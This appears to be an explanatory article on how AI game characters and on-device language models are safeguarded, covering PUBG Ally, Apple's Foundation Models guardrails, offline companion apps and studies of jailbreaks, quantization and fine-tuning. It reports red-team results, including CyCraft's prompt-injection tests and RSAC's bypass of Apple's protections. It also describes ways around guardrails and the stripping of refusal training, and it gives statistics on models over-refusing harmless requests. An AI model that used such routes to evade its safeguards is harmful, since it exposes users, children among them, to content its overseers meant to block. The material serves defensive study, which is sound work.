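If the weights stay fixed during play, a player cannot teach Ella an insult that she then repeats to other players. Every player with the same version also has the same model, so KRAFTON can more easily reproduce a reported fault.

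The assurance does not rule out the company learning from players. Inven Global's *PlayerUnknown's Battlegrounds Launches AI-Powered 'Ally Duo' Mode on the 17th* reports that KRAFTON planned to improve the technology with player data and feedback from the beta. Some information therefore had to leave players' computers, even though the models ran there. It could have been survey answers, match records or speech, which differ greatly in how much they reveal about a person.

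A character can also change without any change to its weights if it has a memory. KRAFTON's developers told NVIDIA that Ally keeps a profile of each player from one match to the next, with the player's name, preferred weapons, favourite landing places and personal details that the player has shared. It also keeps a record of earlier matches together. In playtests, one person asked Ella to look out for a Beryl, a type of rifle, and she began finding it in later matches without another request. Another told her their name once, and she used it in the next match. (PUBG's notes do not mention memory, so the public beta may not have included all of this.)

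Testers liked being remembered, but memory can also make a manipulation last beyond one match. If a player persuades Ella to store a slur as their name, she may greet them with it in every match. Epic's characters in Fortnite forget a conversation after each round, which prevents this but makes them somewhat less warm. KRAFTON could keep most of the warmth by storing only fixed kinds of fact, such as a weapon chosen from a list, and no free text. Ordinary game code can enforce that rule on the player's computer.

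The profile may also conflict with KRAFTON's safety statement, which promises that Ally does not collect or share sensitive personal information, such as home addresses and contact details. Storing a first name and a favourite rifle would not break that promise, but "personal details" could also include an illness or the name of a school. KRAFTON has not explained what determines which details Ally keeps, where the profile is stored, how long it lasts, or whether a player can read and delete it. Even if the profile stays on the player's computer, another member of the household might find it. A delete button would help, and it would work without an internet connection.

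### A local model inside an online game

KRAFTON could withdraw Ella even though her models ran on players' computers, because PUBG is an online game and she appeared only in matches that the company arranged. The beta was scheduled to end at 07:00 UTC on 1 July. A publisher can close such a mode early by no longer arranging matches for it, and players don't need to install anything. The model's files may remain on their disks after the mode closes.

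Closing a mode is a crude remedy because it removes the character for everyone, including the many players who have had no trouble. KRAFTON has not said whether Ally also fetches its instructions from a server before each match. If it does, KRAFTON could correct Ally's behavior by changing those instructions, without closing the mode.

The online match also lets KRAFTON see some of Ella's behaviour. Other players have to see her move and shoot, so her actions must travel over the network, where KRAFTON can presumably record them. Her speech can stay on the player's computer. KRAFTON might therefore notice within a day that Ella had stopped reviving her partners, but not that she had started insulting them.

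KRAFTON can also exert control through player accounts. 곽 reports that the company penalises up to 36,000 PUBG accounts a week for suspected cheating. A player who edited Ella's files to make her aim better would risk the same penalty if the company's checks covered those files. The threat of a penalty would not deter someone who copied the language model and ran it outside the game, but they would gain only a small model with unusual knowledge of PUBG.

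### Characters without a match to close

KRAFTON has fewer fallbacks in *inZOI*, a life simulation in which players create characters and a city for them to live in, than in *PUBG*. Digital Media Wire reported that KRAFTON and NVIDIA had built an on-device language model for both games. In *inZOI*, the model drives a feature called Smart Zoi. *Developer Discusses The Use of AI in Life Sim InZOI* (Goodchild, 2025) explains the feature with the example of a hungry character. Life simulations usually give each need a score, and a character whose hunger reaches 8 out of 10 goes to eat. Smart Zoi can make the character wait if they have a dinner date that evening.

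The model also writes a thought for each action. At the end of the day it writes a diary entry, which it uses to plan the next day. As with Ella, the game limits what a character can physically do, but the thoughts and diaries are free text that nobody has checked in advance. The diary adds a risk, because an odd or unpleasant idea from one day can shape the next day's plan. But players read these texts more than they converse with them, so they have fewer chances to press a character into saying something worse.

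A single-player life simulation does not need a match server, so KRAFTON could switch off Smart Zoi only through an update or a check when the game starts.

*Naraka: Bladepoint*, an action game with AI teammates, is closer to PUBG. Carcasole's *NVIDIA ACE-Powered PUBG Ally AI-Teammates now Available in PUBG Duos* lists it among the games whose characters NVIDIA promised to power with ACE, the set of models behind Ally. ACE includes both on-device and cloud models, so knowing that a game uses ACE is not enough to tell how much control its publisher keeps.

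Single-player mysteries are a harder case than either. The suspects in *Killer on Board*, the locally run research prototype, have to discuss a murder, tell lies and respond to accusations. They cannot refuse everything outside a short list of game terms, as Ella reportedly does, because the game depends on open conversation. The designer can still keep the facts of the case in ordinary code, including who is guilty and which clues the player has found, and use the model only to put them into words. Talking a suspect into a false confession would then make the conversation strange without solving the case.

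## Apple's built-in model: one guarded model shared by many apps

KRAFTON had to supply every part of PUBG Ally itself, including whatever checks Ella's replies. Developers of apps for Apple's phones, tablets, computers or headsets can leave much of that work to Apple. In 2025 Apple let other companies' apps use the language model built into its operating systems, through an interface called the Foundation Models framework. Each device holds one copy of the weights, which outside apps share with Apple's own features, such as its writing tools, so the apps don't contain the model themselves.

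Apple and the app's developer split the powers that Epic held over Darth Vader. A change by Apple can break an app even if its developer has changed nothing.

### From a diary entry to a reply

Apple's *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models* (2025), a recorded talk for developers, uses a diary app as an example. The developer writes instructions, Apple's term for a system prompt, that tell the model to help people write diary entries by asking about their day. Someone then types "Ugh, today was rough." A guardrail that Apple trained checks this sentence along with the developer's instructions. If it finds nothing harmful, the model replies, "What made today rough?", and the guardrail checks that too. The second check should catch harmful replies to prompts worded to get past the first. If either check finds something harmful, the app receives an error instead of a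 reply, and the developer has to decide what to show the person.

The model is also trained to refuse some requests, so it can decline one that the guardrail has allowed. The app then receives a different error from the one for a guardrail block. The difference matters because developers can adjust the guardrail a little but can influence the model's own refusals only by rewording their prompts.

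RSAC's *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?*, a report from the organisers of a security conference, says that users and apps apparently cannot read the model's weights directly. If so, Apple has largely ruled out the hardest of the four users to control, the one who retrains the model. Someone who edits an app's files can still delete the developer's instructions, but the guardrail stays in place because it is part of the operating system. A Mac's owner can also avoid the instructions without editing anything, because macOS 27 includes a command, `fm`, that gives access to the same model without going through an app. The instructions therefore protect people who use the app as intended but don't restrict the model elsewhere on the machine.

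| Power | Apple | The app's developer |
|---|---|---|
| See conversations | Only what people choose to send | Inside the app, or on a server if the app uploads them |
| Filter them | Built-in guardrail | Extra checks in the app |
| Change the model | Through system updates | No |
| Ban a user | Reserves the right | Only from the app's own services |
| Switch the feature off | Reserves the right | Through an app update or a remote setting |

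Apple's rights in the last two rows come from its usage terms for Apple Intelligence, the brand name for its AI features. Apple reserves the right to suspend or disable any part of these features without notice. It does not explain in the terms how it would do this on a phone that never connects to the internet.

### Two settings, and replies in a fixed form

Developers can choose between two guardrail settings for the on-device model. The default runs both checks in full. The other, which Apple calls permissive content transformations, suits apps that rework existing text. For example, a news app that summarises a report of a murder has to handle the violence already in the report.

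In *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, an engineer replying for Apple recommended the permissive setting for summarising news. The engineer described the setting, which takes one line of code to choose, as a way to turn the guardrails off, but warned that the model might still refuse. *Safety and Best Practices*, an online guide for developers, describes the setting more mildly, as changing when the system reports an error and when it tries to produce a safer version of the text. The engineer is the better authority, and a cautious developer should assume that little of Apple's guardrail remains once an app uses this setting.

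Apple also lets developers require replies in a fixed format, a feature called guided generation. In a bakery game, for example, the developer can define a customer's order as a quantity and a flavour from a list of ten. As the model writes, Apple's system software permits only output that fits the definition, so the game always receives an order it can process. This limits the model in much the same way as the behaviour tree limits Ella. The flavour field cannot contain an insult, whatever the player has said to the customer, but a free-text field for the customer's greeting can.

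Typed output of this kind always gets the default guardrail, even if the app has chosen the permissive setting. *False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation for sports data*, another forum thread, describes an app being built to answer questions about snooker using verified facts from the developer's own server. A question about Judd Trump, a professional player, produced a safety error, presumably because of his surname. With the permissive setting, the app answered correctly in plain text. But it needed typed output to decide whether to display a player's card, a match or a table of rankings, and typed output still produced the error.

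*Safety and Best Practices* suggests working around this by requesting plain text laid out as structured data and having the app convert it. The reply is then no longer guaranteed to fit the required form, so the app has to check it. The snooker developer asked whether the model could return only a player's identification number, leaving the app to look up the name. That would help only if the name in the reply is what triggers the guardrail, because the name also appears in the question.

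The same rule is awkward for violent games. A studio that wants to limit what a character can do has good reason to use typed output. If players of its shooter shout "kill him", the studio would also want the permissive setting, since Apple's guardrail screens for violence, self-harm and adult sexual material, according to CyCraft's *A First Look* (2025). It can't use both, so it would have to use plain text and check the form of every reply in its own code, or keep typed output and accept that some ordinary remarks will produce errors.

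### The developer's own checks

Apple tells developers that they remain responsible for what their apps produce, and advises them to add several layers of protection to the guardrail. It compares the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, since a failure gets through only where the holes in every slice line up. (The comparison is slightly generous. A clever piece of wording may defeat several layers for the same reason, so their holes line up more often than chance would suggest.)

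The first layer is the developer's instructions, which Apple trained the model to prioritize over the user's prompts. Apple suggests adding safety rules there, such as answering unhappy diary entries with empathy, but admits that these rules are "not bulletproof". It also warns developers never to copy a user's words into the instructions, because the model would then treat them as the developer's own.

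The next layer is control over what the user can send. An app can pass on whatever the user types, which gives the most freedom and carries the most risk. It can insert the typed words into a longer prompt written by the developer. Or it can offer a list of ready-made prompts, so the developer controls every prompt the model receives. Many games already have players choose lines from a menu. A game that kept the menu and generated only the character's answers would lose the charm of open conversation, but players who couldn't type anything would have very few ways to jailbreak the model.

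The last layer deals with harm specific to the app. Apple's example is an app that invents bagel flavours. Some of its recipes might contain nuts, which a guardrail against violence and sexual content would not block. The developer could show an allergy warning or let people filter recipes by dietary restrictions. A trivia app could use a list of forbidden keywords or, if its developer has the expertise, a separately trained classifier.

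Apple also advises against relying on the model for facts. When asked for popular bagels, the model described a plain bagel as covered in toppings. Apple points out that this mistake might be funny from a customer in a bakery game but would mislead someone who wanted to learn about bagels. Factual errors are therefore less of a problem for game developers than for most others, provided that players don't trust what a character says about medicine or the law.

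### What the contract adds

The permissive setting is available to any developer, so Apple depends partly on its contract to prevent abuse. As of August 2026, the Apple Developer Program License Agreement requires anyone who uses the framework to follow Apple's acceptable-use requirements and "to maintain reasonable guardrails supporting" them. The clause doesn't define "reasonable". A developer who turned off most of Apple's guardrail for a children's story app and put nothing in its place would presumably be in breach, but many less extreme cases are open to argument.

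Apple can enforce the contract against developers much more easily than it could enforce any rule against their customers. It knows who the developers are because it issues the certificates they use to sign their apps. It reserves the right to revoke a certificate for a breach, and says that this may stop a Mac app from running. It can also remove an app from its store. Apple can update the acceptable-use requirements, so an app that complied when it went on sale may later need more protection.

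An earlier version of the clause contained a second duty, since removed, concerning adapters, which are small add-ons that developers could use to fine-tune Apple's model. An adapter leaves the model's original weights unchanged and adds a small number of new ones, about 160 megabytes in total. Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training* recommended adapters for developers who needed the model to keep to a particular style or policy, as designers of game characters do. Each adapter worked with only one version of the model, so developers had to train a new one whenever the model changed. According to Law Insider's *Foundation Models Framework Clause Samples*, the contract required developers to keep their adapters compatible with the current model and warned that an app might otherwise not work with the current operating system.

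Apple has dropped support for adapters as of OS 27, according to *Adapter Training Toolkit*, a June 2026 forum thread in which a developer asked for a version of the training software for the next operating systems. Apple's contract still defines "Adapter", but the clause on the framework no longer mentions compatibility. AppleMagazine reported that the AI terms moved into their own subsection after Apple's developer conference that month. Anyone who built a character on an adapter has to rebuild it from instructions and examples for iOS 27, or use a different model.

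A term in the *visionOS Software License Agreement*, the customer licence for Apple's headset, could help with urgent corrections. Owners can turn off automatic updates of the operating system, but some system files, including language models, may still install automatically for reasons such as public safety and legal requirements. Apple therefore has the right to replace a model even on a headset whose owner has turned off updates. The term may mostly concern smaller models, such as those for dictation. The changes to the shared model that Apple has announced to developers have all come with new versions of the operating system.

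### How well the protections hold

CyCraft, a company that sells AI security products, tested Apple's model in June 2025 on the first beta of macOS 26. Its main test for app developers was for prompt injection, which it defined as trying to override the system prompt through a user's message. The testers put a safety rule in the system prompt and tried 196 messages designed to make the model ignore it. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, judged whether each attack had succeeded, and any guardrail error counted as a successful defence.

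Apple's model and guardrail withstood 70.4% of the 196 attacks, and the other 58 succeeded. Two other small models, Qwen3-4B and GPT-4.1-nano, each withstood 69.5%, and Llama-3.2-3B withstood 55.1%. Apple's lead over Qwen3-4B and GPT-4.1-nano is about two attacks, well within the margin of error of roughly six percentage points either way.

The result was much better for jailbreaks, which in this test meant attempts to obtain harmful or sexual content. On 2,280 such prompts Apple's system scored 99.5%, while the scores that CyCraft gives for other models ranged from 92.9% to 98.6%. The guardrail stopped most of the attempts before the model replied. (These scores are average grades for how fully the model resisted, so they are not directly comparable with the share of injections blocked.)

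The gap between the two tests probably arises because Apple can train a shared guardrail to recognise a request for a bomb in any app, but can't train it on each app's private rules. If a game's instructions forbid a shopkeeper to give discounts, a player's request for one contains nothing harmful, so only the model's obedience to its instructions prevents the discount. In CyCraft's test, almost three in ten attacks on that obedience succeeded. A developer who wants to protect the shop's prices should set them in ordinary code.

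CyCraft also tested Apple's advice to write important rules in capital letters, which takes almost no effort to follow. This raised the share of injections the model withstood from 70.4% to 76.0%, or 11 more attacks out of 196. CyCraft calls the gain significant. If the two runs had used different attacks, a gain this size could easily be due to chance. They apparently used the same ones, which makes the gain more credible, but CyCraft doesn't report how many attacks succeeded only without the capitals and how many succeeded only with them.

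In a third test, an attacking model repeatedly reworded each of 50 harmful requests in response to the answers from Apple's model. CyCraft's staff judged that the answers to 13 of the requests contained technical detail that might help someone do harm. The successful requests were presented as research or simulations. This test is closer than a fixed list of prompts to how a determined person behaves. However, CyCraft itself decided what counted as useful detail, and as a security vendor it has some interest in finding that developers need more testing.

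None of these scores accounts for harmless requests. Since a guardrail error always counted as a success, a guardrail that blocked every message would have scored 100% for both injections and jailbreaks. That same summer, developers in *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?* complained that the guardrails blocked harmless requests. One reported that a beta version blocked "What is the capital of France?" and the same question about other real countries, but answered it for the fictional Gondor and Westeros. The developer guessed that the names of real countries had triggered a rule about politics. The next beta answered all of these questions.

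Apple has replaced the model twice since CyCraft's test, so the test's figures describe a product few people still use. RSAC later got past the protections in 76 of 100 trials and told Apple on 15 October 2025. Hardened systems shipped 160 days later, on 24 March 2026.

In the earlier calculation of update delay, those 160 days are the time needed to prepare a fix, before any customer has installed it. Epic corrected Vader's swearing in less than three hours. The comparison is a little unfair, since Epic had to stop one character from saying certain words, while Apple had to strengthen a system on which many unrelated apps depend. Still, the difference shows that a large supplier with control over updates will not necessarily fix things fast. A developer who learned of the weakness in the meantime could not have repaired Apple's guardrail, only added checks to the app or withdrawn the feature.

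### What a central update can break

Apple's control over the model also means that an app's behavior can change even if its developer changes nothing. Apple's *Foundation Models updates*, a log of changes for developers, told them twice in 2026 to retest their prompts, once for iOS 26.4 and once for iOS 27, because the model changes when a person updates the operating system. It advised them to maintain separate prompts for each version of the model if necessary. Customers update at different times, so an app on sale in late 2026 may run with the original iOS 26 model on one phone, the 26.4 model on another and the iOS 27 model on a third. A developer who dislikes Apple's new model can't restore the previous version, the way OpenAI did for everyone when GPT-4o began to flatter people.

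Several developers have reported that working features broke. One wrote in *Plenty of LanguageModelSession.GenerationError.refusal errors after 26.4 update* that prompts that had never been refused were now refused often. Even a request for a true-or-false answer could fail. A second developer, whose app turned transcribed speech into structured data, saw refusals rise from near zero to roughly 30% of requests. About 80% of the refused requests succeeded when the app retried them with a slightly different randomness setting. If that held generally, one retry would cut the failure rate from 30% to about 6%, but users would wait longer.

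A refusal that disappears on a retry was a close decision, and close decisions on harmful requests may be just as unstable. An app that automatically retries refused requests therefore gives every user, including a malicious one, another chance to get a response.

The reports from the iOS 27 beta are similar. In the thread *Foundation Models*, the maker of a health app described a feature that wrote short summaries of a user's glucose readings and menstrual cycle. It had worked since early 2026, evidently even after the change to 26.4. On the second beta of iOS 27, the model refused every prompt. The permissive setting made no difference, because the guardrail was letting the prompts through and the model itself was refusing them. The maker of a journaling app replied that they had the same problem, though identical code had worked on iOS 26.

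*Has something in FoundationModels guardrails changed recently?* describes customer complaints that a developer had begun to receive about an app already on sale. Requests that had worked a couple of weeks earlier were now failing the guardrail, and the failures had started around the release of iOS 26.5. Apple's log lists no change to the model or the guardrail for that release. Apple may have made an unannounced change, or customers may have been typing different things, and the developer could not tell which.

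These reports come from individuals on a forum where people go when something has failed, so they show that some apps broke but not how many. Beta versions also exist partly to expose such faults before the public release.

Apple describes the trend differently. *What's new in the Foundation Models framework* (2026) says that Apple adjusted the guardrails in iOS 26.4 to reduce false positives and was making further improvements in iOS 27, but it gives no figures. This statement and most of the complaints can both be true, because the 26.4 thread and the health app concern refusals by the model, not the guardrail. Apple may have loosened the guardrail while training the model to be more cautious. However, the snooker app and the 26.5 report do concern the guardrail, so Apple evidently hasn't eliminated its false positives.

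Simple arithmetic shows why complaints about false positives tend to outnumber complaints about harm. Suppose that 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, and that a guardrail catches 99% of harmful requests but wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it would block 99 of the 100 harmful ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. About 99% of the blocked requests would be harmless, even though most people would call the guardrail accurate. Reducing wrong blocks to 0.1% would still leave about 1,000 of them for every 99 correct ones. These rates are invented, and Apple's may be better or worse, but the imbalance is hard to avoid when nearly all requests are harmless.

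A guardrail's threshold is harder to choose when many apps share it. The health app needs a model that will discuss progesterone, while the developer of a story app for small children might prefer one that won't. Apple ships the same model to both. Its permissive setting is only a partial solution because it does not affect the model's own refusals.

Testing is the developer's main defence, and it detects large failures easily. If an update raised the refusal rate to 30%, a test with 20 typical prompts would almost certainly reveal it, since the chance of seeing no refusals would be 0.7 to the power of 20, or less than 1 in 1,000. Smaller changes take far more prompts to detect. To distinguish reliably between refusal rates of 1% and 2%, a developer would need about 2,300 prompts for each version of the model. Apple's new Evaluations framework, announced with iOS 27, automates tests of this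 kind. The Apple engineer in *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?* says the guardrails also vary with the phone's language and region, so an app that passes in American English could still fail in Mexican Spanish.

### When an app brings a different model

At first, the framework worked only with Apple's model. Since June 2026, Apple has let developers use nearly any language model through the same interface, on the device or on a server. Apple published connectors for local models and said that Anthropic and Google would provide connectors for their server models. To switch models, a developer changes only the few lines of code that name the model.

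Apple's guardrails do not appear to apply when a developer swaps in another local model. Apple's reference material presents the guardrail setting as an option for creating Apple's own on-device model. The change log describes the improved guardrails as part of that model, and Apple's 2026 talk mentions guardrails only when discussing it. Apple has also announced that the core of the framework will become open source and run on Linux servers, where there would be no Apple operating system to check anything. A developer who uses another local model should therefore assume that the only safeguards on its replies are the model's own training and whatever the developer adds. This is easy to miss because in 2025, when there was only one model, Apple told developers that the framework itself came with guardrails.

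Apple's contract now seems to require developers to maintain reasonable guardrails for every model an app connects, including models that Apple's own guardrail doesn't cover. The older clause, as Law Insider reproduces it, applied to "the model accessed by" the framework, but Apple now writes "a model". If this reading is right, a developer who gives up Apple's guardrail must replace it.

Apple's larger model, which runs on its Private Cloud Compute servers, has a filter. It gives developers no more control than the small model, and in one respect less. On the forum's *Foundation Models* page, a developer complains that the larger model lacks the permissive setting and would not extract the names and depths of sunken warships from published articles. Apple can change this model for everyone at once, as Epic could with Vader. But Apple says it stores no prompts sent to these servers, so it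 has deliberately given up the record of conversations that would help it decide what to change.

Overblocking gives developers a reason to leave Apple's model. One contributor to *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?* was building an app for people's own writing. A journal entry about a violent crime against a friend triggered the guardrail, and the developer considered sending such texts to a downloaded model instead. The entries that Apple's guardrail had marked as most sensitive would then go to a model that Apple does not check. The end of adapters gives developers another reason to leave. A forum reply in *Download link broken for Foundation Models Adaptor Training Toolkit* directs a disappointed developer to Core AI, Apple's software for running other models on its devices. A stricter shared guardrail may therefore make some apps less safe if their developers respond by avoiding it.

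### Google's and Microsoft's shared models

Developers who use Gemini Nano, the model that Android's system service shares among apps, depend on Google as much as iPhone developers depend on Apple. The service can in principle replace the model without a new version of the operating system, so a correction might arrive sooner. But developers would have less warning of a change and less time to test their prompts than Apple's beta versions give iPhone developers. Developers who use Firebase's mixed mode need to test their prompts on both Gemini Nano and the cloud model, because a prompt that one answers may fail on the other.

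Microsoft's counterpart is Phi Silica, a small language model introduced for Copilot+ PCs, which are Windows computers with a special processor for AI. Windows filters both the prompt and the reply, as Apple's system does. Apple gives developers a choice of two settings, while Microsoft lets them decide how severe content must be before the filter blocks it, separately for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. A shooting game could allow more violent language while staying strict about sexual content, which would suit a character like Ella better than either of Apple's settings. But a careless developer could loosen the wrong category, so Microsoft has to rely on developers' judgement, much as Apple relies on "reasonable guardrails".

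A shared model only helps customers whose devices have it. Apple expects apps to check whether its model is available and to offer something else if the phone is too old or is still downloading the weights. The original hardware requirement for Microsoft's Phi Silica excluded most Windows computers then in use. A studio that wants the same character on every customer's machine still has to include a model in the game.

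## Open-weight models packed into apps: does safety training last?

Developers who can't rely on a phone's built-in model seldom train a new one, because it is far cheaper to download an open-weight model and build the app around it. The model's maker has usually trained it to refuse harmful requests. The developer depends heavily on that training, because the maker cannot see the conversations or correct the copy on a customer's phone.

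Layla, a $19.99 companion app for iPhones, downloads a 4-gigabyte language model when first opened and can then chat without an internet connection. Customers choose a ready-made personality or create their own. Its maker, Layla Network, advertises "no censorship" in the App Store, where the app is rated 4+. An earlier 2026 listing, also rated 4+, included role-play among the features. The closest thing to a safeguard in either listing is a disclaimer that Layla is purely for entertainment and that nobody should take its output seriously.

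Wraith.Chat, a free app with paid extras, offers open-weight models of 1 billion to 12 billion parameters for offline role-play. It is rated 4+, and its developer advertises "Total control, no restrictions". The only check described in the listing is a review of characters that users submit to a public library. Users can also write characters for themselves or import them from other sites, apparently without review.

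Neither listing mentions a content filter or an age check, though listings are advertisements and may leave things out. Age ratings for similar apps vary widely. XCO's *OfflineAI*, a companion app with a built-in model, is rated 17+, as was Layla in Layla Network's older listing in another country's store. On Google Play, *On-Device AI Local LLM* is rated "Everyone". Some developers put the responsibility on the customer, including ToolNeuron (2026), which makes an offline assistant for Android and states in its terms that users are solely responsible for everything they generate.

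Layla and Wraith.Chat also let every customer make changes that, in most games, would require tampering with the files. Wraith.Chat includes a system prompt editor. Layla can load models that customers obtain elsewhere, including some whose refusals have been trained away. Once a customer switches models, the original model's safety training no longer has any effect.

No published study seems to have observed how people use offline companions. The audience may be small, since Layla has 33 ratings on the App Store and Wraith.Chat has one. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of role-play on the server-run service Character.AI, found clear demand for intimate role-play and complaints about too little sexual content. It warns that heavy restrictions may drive users to less regulated platforms. Offline apps would be an obvious choice for these users, but nobody has shown that they switch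 to them.

### How often small models break their rules

The best evidence on these apps therefore comes from laboratory tests of the kind of model inside them. In November, Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested three chat models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. At full precision, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45% of 400 jailbreak prompts. The three models also fully or partly refused between 17% and 26% of 250 harmless requests from a test for excessive caution. Small models thus make both kinds of mistake, and a game that often mentions swords and poison will provoke many needless refusals.

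The choice of model makes a large difference to how often harmful requests are refused. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) tested five models on harmful medical requests. At full precision, their refusal rates ranged from 10% to 75%.

A model in a companion app can also handle dangerous requests well and still play a lover to a child. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test, includes a prompt in which a user declares a possessive attachment to a character called Dany. Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, a server-run model, replied in character with a passionate declaration of love. Grok failed 33.1% of the test's prompts, and Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model far too large for a phone, failed 33.6%. A small model could do better or worse, but these results give little reason to expect a larger one to solve the problem.

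*Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, by Wang, He and colleagues (2025), is the broadest test of small models. They put 70 harmful questions, five from each of 14 categories, to 59 models with up to 5 billion parameters. They asked each question directly and then with 11 kinds of jailbreak, and another model judged whether the replies were harmful. When asked directly, 22 models gave harmful answers to more than half of the questions. Averaged over all 12 methods, including direct questioning, 36 models gave harmful answers more than 40% of the time.

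For a game or toy, the categories of harmful content matter as much as the totals. Hate speech was among the hardest to obtain, with an average success rate below 35%. The rate was between 35% and 50% for pornography and above 50% for harm to children. These figures are rough because each category had only five questions, and they come from deliberate attempts to obtain harmful answers, not from ordinary play.

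Some of the apparent safety came from a lack of ability. Several weak models resisted elaborate jailbreaks better than direct questions because they couldn't follow the attacker's request. When they did comply, they often repeated vague phrases, which makes them less useful to a criminal. Vagueness is less of a safeguard in a toy, because an insult doesn't need to be detailed or coherent to upset a child.

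Many of the 59 models are also old. NobodyWho, the maker of an offline chat app released in 2026, offers newer models such as Google's Gemma 4. Developers should treat the published rates as a reason to test a model, not as an estimate of how it will behave.

### Size matters less than training

Across the 59 models, Wang and colleagues found almost no relationship between size and average vulnerability (a correlation of +0.11, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). This average combines two opposite tendencies. More capable models were better at recognising a harmful question asked plainly, but also better at following the long stories and gradual persuasion that some jailbreaks depend on.

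Within a model family, larger models tended to give fewer harmful answers to plain questions. The versions of Qwen3 with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 14 billion parameters gave harmful answers to 36%, 24%, 23% and 20% of these questions. The last two differ by only two questions out of 70, which could easily be chance. In the StableLM-2 family, the rate was 76% for a chat model with 1.6 billion parameters and 19% for one with 12 billion, but the two may differ in more than size.

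Training can greatly change how often a model answers harmful questions, even when its size stays the same. MiniCPM-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, is available with and without an extra stage of training on pairs of better and worse answers. The version without that stage answered 19% of the direct harmful questions, while the version with it answered 46%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the pairs rewarded helpfulness and included too few examples of good refusals.

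The examples used in distillation, the technique KRAFTON used for Ella, also affect how easily a model can be jailbroken. A 1.5-billion-parameter model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning failed 29% of the time across the 12 methods. Two others of the same size, whose training included examples of reasoning about safety, failed 7% and 2% of the time. These low rates show that a model small enough for a phone can be hard to jailbreak, though a model that refused too many requests would also score well.

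### What quantization does to refusals

A developer who has found a well-behaved model usually ships a quantized copy of it, often with each weight rounded to one of 16 values (4 bits). The copy usually writes nearly as well as the original, but that doesn't guarantee that it refuses the same requests.

Kaya found that the effect of 4-bit quantization on safety depends on the model. The 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of the 400 jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0% for the original. This was not a clear improvement in safety, because the copy also seemed to refuse more harmless requests that were worded like jailbreaks. In a test where each reply had already begun to comply, the 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B went on to produce harmful content in 24.2% of cases, compared with 18.0% for the original. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either test.

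The shift in behaviour came from the particular rounding errors in each copy, so two 4-bit copies of the same model can behave differently. Kaya tested whether any small disturbance of the weights would push a given model in the same direction, using altered copies of the two affected models with errors as large as those from rounding but in a different pattern. Random or shuffled errors produced changes in behaviour that were close to zero on average. Reversing the sign of every real rounding error appeared to reverse the shift.

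Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, found much larger losses among 51 versions of six models. Eleven used AWQ or GPTQ, two common methods of quantizing to 4 bits. In seven of those 11, the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 percentage points while writing quality held steady or improved, so a developer who checked only the writing would probably have approved all seven.

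Kadadekar reports that refusals fell by 23 points after Llama-3.2-3B was quantized with AWQ, while Kaya found no significant change. The studies used different software to make the quantized copies and different prompts to test them, so both results may be right. If so, developers can't judge a copy's safety by the name of the quantization method alone.

The results agree better on GGUF, the file format that Layla accepts. In a common 4-bit version of it, called Q4_K_M, no model's refusal rate changed by more than 2.7 points in Kadadekar's main comparison, and neither of the two models that Kaya tested shifted significantly. At 2 bits, Kadadekar found changes of up to 16 points. (Apple also uses 2 bits, but it trains the model further after compression, which neither study covers.)

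Two other comparisons had conflicting results. In *MOMAT* (2026), quantization raised the success of attacks on a 7-billion-parameter model by 3.0 and 4.4 points on two sets of prompts, but slightly lowered it on a 13-billion-parameter model. Wang and colleagues found that quantized versions of Qwen2.5 resisted jailbreaks slightly better than the originals. The safest conclusion, which Kaya and Kadadekar both reach, is that a developer should test the exact file that customers will receive.

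Such a test should compare rates over many prompts. In Kaya's study, even an 8-bit copy with no significant change in its overall rate of harmful replies received a different verdict on 3% to 10% of individual prompts. About as many replies became harmless as became harmful. A studio that keeps a list of awkward questions its character once answered well should therefore ask them all again after compressing the model.

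### When the user holds the weights

All of these tests leave the model's safety training in place. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) points out that anyone with the weights can run the model without a separate filter. They can also remove the refusal training by fine-tuning.

A developer can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident. Studios often fine-tune a model on their own scripts to give a character the right voice. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) cite several studies in which fine-tuning without harmful examples undid a model's safeguards. In their own experiments, they suppressed knowledge related to biological weapons with circuit breaking, a technique that scrambles a model's internal processing of chosen subjects. Further training on Wikipedia text quickly made the technique ineffective.

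For a game studio, this accident is probably a greater danger than sabotage. If fine-tuning a model to talk like a pirate also weakens its refusals, every customer gets the fault. Someone who deliberately strips the safeguards from a game character changes only their own copy, unless they share it. Repeating the safety tests after fine-tuning, and again after quantization, would catch the most serious damage.

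### Leaving subjects out of the training data

O'Brien and colleagues tried to make a safeguard that survives fine-tuning by filtering dangerous material out of the model's training data. They compiled a list of technical terms from papers related to biological threats. In the two-stage version of their filter, any document with at least two of those terms went to a small classifier, which judged whether the subject was dangerous or ordinary biology. More than 90% of documents contained too few of the terms to need the classifier, so the filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

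They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on all the data and some on filtered data. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests of knowledge and common sense. They did much worse on questions about the forbidden subject, and no better than chance in the version of the test without multiple-choice options.

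The filtered models also resisted fine-tuning on the missing material for up to 10,000 steps, covering about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words), while earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps. The researchers admit that 10,000 steps is not many, since a person who can run 100 can easily run more. They think finding good training material would be harder, because the dataset they used had cost its makers more than $200,000.

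When the researchers put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models could still use it. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two methods work well together, but no combination withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied passages.

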